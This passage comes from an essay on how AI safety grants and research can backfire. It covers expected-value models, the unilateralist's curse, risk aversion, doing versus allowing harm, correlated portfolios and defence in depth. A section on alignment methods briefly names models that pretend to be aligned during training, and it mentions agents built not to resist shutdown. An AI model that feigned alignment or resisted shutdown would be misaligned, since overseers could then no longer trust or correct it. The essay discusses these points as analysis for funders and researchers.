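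Two changes that reduce a project's expected value equally can have very different effects on its chance of doing harm. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of having an effect (q) and an 80% chance that any effect is good (s), with gain and harm equal in size. Its chance of doing harm is 4%. Halving q halves the expected value and lowers the chance of harm to 2%. Lowering s to 65% also halves the expected value but raises the chance of harm to 7%.

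The newer model also lacks much of the evidence needed to estimate backfire. Rethink Priorities has little data on what other funders would have done. It notes that one bad project can damage related ones, especially in policy, and that this may matter most for AI grants. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the model also leaves out indirect effects. This omission is serious for AI safety because crowding out, safety-washing and political backlash are all indirect.

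### What funders and experts can judge

AI safety funders publish more about their screening criteria than about the results. Coefficient Giving and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund both say they consider possible harm, but outsiders can't tell how many applications they rejected as harmful or whether those rejections were right. Funders could make their screening easier to check by recording an estimate of q and s for every grant and publishing the totals, without naming anyone.

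Luke Muehlhauser, a grant investigator who worked mostly on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he investigated an AI project for its long-term benefits, he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". So he mostly funded indirect work, such as training people and building knowledge.

His experience is evidence that careful investigation doesn't always raise s far above 50%. But it is one person's summary, and it mostly concerns governance. Training programs such as MATS don't clearly avoid the problem either, because their value depends on the work their trainees go on to do.

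Another researcher objected that some technical work, such as studying what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory, has a clear benefit but no equally specific way of causing harm. He said a firefighter doesn't stop spraying a burning wall because something unexpected might happen when it gets wet. His objection is a good reason to ask, in step 3, for specific ways a project could cause harm. It is weaker for projects such as regulation, where people can already describe several.

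*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives some evidence of how reliable experts' judgments are. It describes a test built from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used only the judgments they held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimated that human experts would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time.

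Agreement would probably be lower on an ordinary set of applications, which includes close calls. More importantly, Baig and colleagues explain that the benchmark measures which proposals experienced researchers prefer. Researchers can agree that a proposal is excellent without knowing whether it would do harm. They may well be worse at predicting harm, because they often find out whether a method worked but seldom learn what its publication led other people to do.

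### When one person can act alone

Even people with good judgment can cause harm if any one of them can go ahead without the others. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five research teams independently discover something that might be dangerous to publish. If four keep it secret and one publishes, it becomes public. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic team, which is also the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

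Suppose five teams are each deciding whether to publish, and publication has a true value of −1. Each team estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Each team has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, but the chance that at least one does is 58%. If they decided by majority vote instead, they would publish about 3% of the time.

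Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite error. If publication would be good, with a true value of +1, each team has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so there is a 58% chance that at least one team blocks it. The table compares five rules.

| Rule | Chance of going ahead if the true value is −1 | Chance of going ahead if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can act | 58% | Over 99.9% |
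| Anyone can act, but only if their estimate is above +1 | 11% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act if the average of the five estimates is above zero | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Averaging the estimates works best here, because a vote doesn't record how strongly each team feels. But the teams may not know one another, or may be unable to discuss the finding safely. Setting a higher bar for acting alone prevents most of the harm without any discussion. Each team needs some idea of how many others could do the same thing, because the bar should be higher when more of them could.

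These figures assume that the teams make independent errors. If all five rely on the same argument, they will be right or wrong together, and their vote will favor the harmful action 16% of the time, as often as one team would. A funder who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it before sharing their own reasoning.

A single funder choosing among many proposals has a similar problem. If 100 proposals each have a true value of −1 and the funder makes errors of the same size, about 16 will look worth funding, and the best-looking one will seem worth about +1.5. The more proposals a funder considers, the more sceptical they should be of the one they rate highest, particularly if they think most proposals of that kind do harm.

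The original form of the curse also applies to grantmaking, since a harmful project needs only one willing funder. Funders can reduce the danger by telling one another why they turned a project down. A list of rejections without reasons isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether funders feared the project would do harm or doubted it would achieve anything.

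## How much weight each risk should get in a portfolio

A funder who has estimated the odds and sizes of a project's possible effects still has to decide how much risk of harm to accept for a given chance of doing good. Under plain expected value, making a grant that does 10 units of harm is as bad as turning down one that would have done 10 units of good. Project A (a 5% chance of +100, otherwise nothing) and project B (a 60% chance of +22.8 and a 40% chance of −21.7) are then equally good, because both are worth 5 on average.

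A funder who minds harm more than this can multiply it by a weight, w:

value = q[sG − w(1 − s)H].

With w at 1, this is ordinary expected value. Raising w makes backfire count for more but doesn't change how much failure counts. B's value turns negative when w is above about 1.6, but A is worth 5 at any w because it can't do harm. The investors that *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* warns about share a project's gains but not its harms, so they act as if w were zero.

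Some people set w above 1 because they dislike risk, and others because they think causing harm is morally worse than failing to help.

### Risk to the world and risk to one's own record

Risk-averse people will accept a lower average result to avoid a bad one, but they differ on what counts as bad. Some care about how the world turns out, and others about how much difference they make themselves.

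Wanting to avoid bad outcomes can lead to different choices than wanting each effort to make a difference. Fire insurance almost always pays nothing, so it would disappoint someone who wanted each year's premium to make a difference. Cautious people buy it because it pays out when their house has burned down. A long-shot project to prevent an AI catastrophe is similar, since it helps in the cases that would otherwise go worst. Aversion to bad outcomes can therefore make a high failure risk more acceptable. It can also count against a project, such as one that is most likely to backfire when the world is already in trouble.

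Donors who are averse to risk in the difference they make will value a project less for its chance of failure, even when it can't do harm. Suppose a donor values results by the square root of the good they do. This donor would give up project A for any certain gain above 0.25 units, a twentieth of A's average value.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that this attitude conflicts with pure benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, if nobody helps, a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). A steady project adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. An uneven project adds nothing on heads and, say, 21 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. The uneven project is better for the world because both projects give the same chance of 10, but its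 other outcome is 21 instead of 20. Yet a donor who hates making no difference may choose the steady one.

The attitude can also leave a group worse off. In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing 0.1 lives. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. If each is sufficiently averse to achieving nothing, both choose the safe project and together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. They would have saved four lives for certain if both had chosen the risky project.

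A dislike of unclear odds can have the same effect. Greaves and colleagues imagine two people betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. One bets on black and the other on red, so one of them is sure to win. A winning bet saves 10 lives if they use an urn that is half black and half red, and slightly more if they use one whose mix nobody knows. Both may prefer the urn with known odds, even though using the other would certainly save more lives in total.

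These examples are a good argument against each researcher or donor trying to avoid failure separately. If two alignment methods depend on opposite assumptions, it may be worth having someone work on each, even though one of them will achieve nothing. But the examples depend on the risks offsetting each other, so they give no reason to ignore harm that all the projects might do together.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that wanting to make a difference oneself often comes from wanting a meaningful life, and they don't claim it is immoral. They note that a group that is risk-averse about what it achieves together would avoid Rio and Renzo's mistake, though they wonder why the group should be limited to any particular set of people. The philosopher Lara Buchak is more sympathetic to dividing donations. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, she argues that avoiding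 risk and avoiding unclear odds can each be a good reason to support several charities rather than only the most promising one.

The choice of rule matters a lot for work on existential risk. Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* compares a "conservative" project with a "risky" one, which could have larger effects but is less likely to have any effect and less certain to help. In the table, each extra point means roughly ten times as much value per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so scores are comparable only within a row.

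| Rule | Risky project | Conservative project | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Moderate aversion to the worst states of the world | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, with strong aversion to unclear odds | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate aversion to having no effect or doing harm | −5 | −3 | 1 |

Aversion to the worst states of the world doesn't change how the projects rank, but even moderate aversion to risk in how much difference one makes can put both existential-risk projects below doing nothing. Suppose a donor would give up surely saving 10 people for a gamble on saving 1,000 only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of working. At a 1% chance, both options would save 10 people on average. On one of Duffy's models, this donor should reject every existential-risk project Duffy considered.

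The label "risky" covers both a high chance of failure and doubt about whether the work will help or harm, so the scores don't show which of the two is the problem. A funder who wants to guard against backfire should give extra weight only to the risk of harm. Otherwise the funder will also exclude projects that are unlikely to succeed but harmless.

### Is causing harm worse than failing to help?

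Many moral philosophers think doing harm requires a stronger justification than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's version, in which people's right not to be harmed by others is stronger than their right to be helped by them. Applied to grants, this principle gives backfire more weight than a missed opportunity, but it doesn't determine how much more. It also allows exceptions. For example, most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

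It is also unclear how many backfires count as doing harm. When a company reads a reassuring safety report and drops its other precautions, the company makes the dangerous choice. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland use the term "enabling harm" for cases such as removing a barrier that was holding back a threat. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. Some backfires that happen through other people's decisions might count as enabling harm. Crowding out is harder to classify, because the harm comes from stopping someone else from helping. Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as morally similar to allowing harm, unless the rescue depended on resources that belonged to someone else. If these philosophers are right, w should depend on how a project backfires as well as on how bad the result is.

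Giving harm extra weight can also count against almost any action. *The Paralysis Argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) starts from the fact that everyday actions have large, unforeseeable effects on the distant future. Suppose an action is equally likely to cause 100 units of unforeseen good or 100 units of unforeseen harm. These cancel out when w is 1, but when w is 1.1 their expected value is −5, which outweighs a foreseeable benefit of 1. Since nearly every action has such effects, the best course would be to do as little as possible. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* traces the problem to an imbalance in which causing a harm is worse than allowing it, but causing a benefit is not correspondingly better than allowing it.

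*Better difference-making views* raises a similar problem for people who are averse to risk in the difference they make. Acting and not acting may be equally likely to lead to a tornado, but a tornado that follows one might not have followed the other. Someone who compares each result with what would have happened otherwise will sometimes count an extra tornado as one they caused.

Charlotte Franziska Unruh replies that the stricter standard for doing harm shouldn't apply when an action, judged beforehand, leaves everyone's risk the same. A trip to the shops, for example, may change who gets hurt decades later without raising anyone's chance of getting hurt. Her reply suggests that funders could sensibly give extra weight to harms they can trace through a specific route, such as a published finding that helps developers, but no extra weight to butterfly effects. Mogensen and MacAskill prefer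 instead to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future.

### A hundred copies of project B

A risk-averse funder can judge a whole portfolio differently from its parts. A single copy of B does harm 40% of the time. If the funder backs 100 copies, the average total is +500. If their results are independent, the total has about a 1% chance of being harmful, because that would require 48 or fewer copies to help.

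Now suppose all 100 projects rely on one assumption, for example that companies will use safer methods to reduce risk rather than to deploy more. Each project has an 80% chance of helping if the assumption is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. If both cases are equally likely, each project still has a 60% chance of helping overall, and the average total is still +500. But the chance that the portfolio does harm is now about 48%, because it will probably lose about 390 units if the assumption is wrong.

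| Portfolio | Average total | Chance that the total is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy of B | +5 | 40% |
| 100 independent copies | +500 | 1% |
| 100 copies that share an assumption | +500 | 48% |
| 50 copies that need the assumption to be true and 50 that need it to be false | +500 | 0.5% |

Funding 100 projects that all depend on the same assumption is more likely to do net harm than funding one of them. The link between the projects would be hard to notice, because the correlation between any two projects' results is only one sixth. If equally good projects exist that depend on the opposite assumption, splitting the money between the two groups removes nearly all of the risk of net harm without lowering the average result.

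By contrast, a hundred independent copies of Project A have only a 0.6% chance of achieving nothing. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of success if it is true and none if it is false, the chance of achieving nothing is about 50%. Diversification doesn't protect against a shared wrong assumption here either, but the worst result is still zero.

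The portfolio's value also depends on whether the funder applies the weight on harm, w, to each project or to the total. With w at 2, each copy of B is worth about −3.7, so a funder who judged projects one at a time would reject all 100. If the funder applies the same weight to the total, the portfolio is worth about 499 when the copies are independent. With the shared assumption, it is worth about 303, and it drops below zero only when w is above about 3.5. A funder who cares about the net effect on the world should apply the weight to the total. A funder who thinks each harm wrongs particular people may not accept that good done elsewhere makes up for it, and would apply the weight to each project.

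### Doubling the whole field

In his 80,000 Hours interview with Karnofsky, Wiblin said he could accept that one person's project might easily do harm, but found it hard to see how doubling every kind of safety work at once could be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky didn't see a conflict. With a larger sample, he said, "your noise goes down", because the errors in different people's projects are partly unrelated and some offset each other.

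If gains and harms are the same size and each project has a 51% chance of helping, about 160 independent projects have a 60% chance of doing good overall. Reaching 95% takes about 6,800 projects. But if the correlation between any two projects is just 0.01, the chance never rises above about 58%, however many projects there are. Karnofsky's answer therefore depends on how much the field's beliefs overlap.

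The backfire risks of different AI safety projects probably overlap quite a lot. Most alignment research assumes that people should stay in control of AI, and Karnofsky suspects this could turn out to be a mistake. Doubling the field would double its reliance on that assumption. One large funder also pays for much of the work, so its judgement affects many projects at once. Wider disagreement within the field, for instance over whether to concentrate control of AI or spread it, makes a single shared error less likely to affect most of the work.

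Karnofsky's reassurance applies only to the field as a whole. He said that anyone choosing a particular project still has to accept its downside, and that even someone trying to double the size of the field might do it in a counterproductive way.

### Safety methods that fail together

Companies increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several protections so that one can hold if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the methods always fail together, it is still 10%.

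Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of combining ten safety methods. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, the system is no safer than one with a single method that fails 1% of the time. A company that assumed the methods fail independently, and so believed the one-in-ten-billion estimate of failure, might deploy a system it would otherwise have held back, and the safety work would then have backfired.

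Dung and Mai judged seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Among these conditions were sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend early in training to be aligned, and models that behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations. Three of the cheapest methods share almost all their weaknesses:

- RLHF
- a version of RLHF in which another AI, following written principles, gives the feedback
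- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model

Five of the seven conditions could make all three approaches fail. The approaches are cheap partly because they fit into the way companies already train models, which also helps explain why they fail together.

A more promising pair is debate between AI systems and representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns in a model's internal activity. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, and representation engineering doesn't depend on people being able to judge answers. The pair covers every condition except bad generalisation, although nobody knows whether the two would work well together. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, avoids the generalisation problem, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary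 models, so companies have little reason to build it.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if its weaknesses differ from those of the methods already in use. Suppose the existing method fails 10% of the time. Adding another that fails 10% of the time in exactly the same conditions leaves the chance that both fail at 10%, while adding an independent one that fails 40% of the time lowers it to 4%. They also want researchers to keep some methods in reserve, such as agents designed not to resist shutdown, in case the current approach starts to go wrong. Their yes-or-no ratings for each condition are tentative judgements, not experimental results, and don't show how likely each condition is. But the arithmetic is sound, and the case for funding unfashionable methods doesn't depend on every rating being right.

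Correlation can sometimes help. Karnofsky points out that stopping the theft of AI models brings little benefit until nearly every leading company can do it, because a thief can target the company with the weakest security. If ten companies each have an independent 90% chance of securing their models, there is a 35% chance that all of them succeed. If they shared a method that worked either everywhere or nowhere, that chance would be 90%. Protection against sabotage is different, since three trustworthy models are much better than none.

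### What it costs to limit harm

Funders and researchers can also change the projects themselves. Some changes raise s, the chance that an effect is good, and others lower H, the size of the harm, but all of them lose some of the benefit.

| Tool | Main effect | Good it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stages with stopping points | Raises s among projects that continue and lowers H for those that stop | Successes that look bad early on |
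| Reversible steps | Lowers H | Gains that other people can undo |
| Limited publication | Lowers H | Progress by researchers who never see the work |
| Pairing projects with opposite side effects | Lowers H | Money, and any benefits that cancel out |
| Outside review | Raises s | Good projects that reviewers reject |

Stopping points work only if early results are informative. Suppose a funder pays for a tenth of project B and continues only if the results seem good. If that judgement is right 80% of the time, the expected value rises from 5 to 8.8 and the chance of full-scale harm falls from 40% to 8%. There is also a 12% chance that the funder stops a good project. If the judgement is right less than 61% of the time, it would have been better to commit at the start. Early judgements that unreliable are a real danger in AI safety, where crowding out or a political backlash may take years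 to show. For a harmless long shot like A, a stopping point can save money but can't prevent harm, and it may end the project just before it succeeds.

Making a project easier to reverse has a simpler trade-off, since it reduces the harm but may also reduce the gain. An expiry date, for example, ends a bad law but may also end a good one. Halving the harm from B raises its expected value from 5 to 9.3, which is worth doing unless it also cuts the gain by more than about a third. It also makes B worth funding for someone who would otherwise suspend judgement because they can only place its chance of helping between 40% and 70%.

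Most of the benefit of research comes from other people using it, so limiting publication loses much of that benefit. In the earlier example, a paper that made safety research 10% faster gained the field 30 researcher-years, and each 1% that it sped up capabilities research took away about 3. If only a tenth of safety researchers see the paper, the gain falls to 3 researcher-years. Even if the restricted version never leaks, restriction is therefore better only when publication would speed up capabilities research by more than 9%. Few papers are likely to do that, and restriction should be reserved for those that might.

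Pairing is most useful when people disagree about which danger is greater. The licensing law in the earlier example makes losing control of AI less likely but makes a seizure of power by a small group more likely. It is worth passing only if the chance of losing control is above 10%. Suppose campaigners add protections for whistleblowers and limits on officials' powers, which together remove four fifths of the added risk of a seizure of power. The threshold then falls to 2%, and many more people can support the package. But lawmakers could drop the protections and pass the licensing law alone, which is the outcome the campaigners were trying to avoid.

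Outside review can be the cheapest of these tools. Suppose 60 of 100 projects like B would help and 40 would do harm. If reviewers stop 30 of the harmful projects and 12 of the good ones, s rises from 60% to 83% and the total rises from 500 to 877. The benefit shrinks if each reviewer has a veto, because reviewers would stop more good projects.

Reviewers who share the applicants' assumptions are unlikely to catch the error that matters most in a large portfolio, a false assumption shared by many projects. If the assumption behind the 100 projects is wrong, about 60 of them do harm, and these reviewers may approve them all. A funder of alignment research would probably learn more about backfire from someone like Casper, who thinks much of that research increases the danger, than from another alignment researcher. Casper might also reject a lot of good work, so the funder should ask for his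 reasons but not let him make the final decision.
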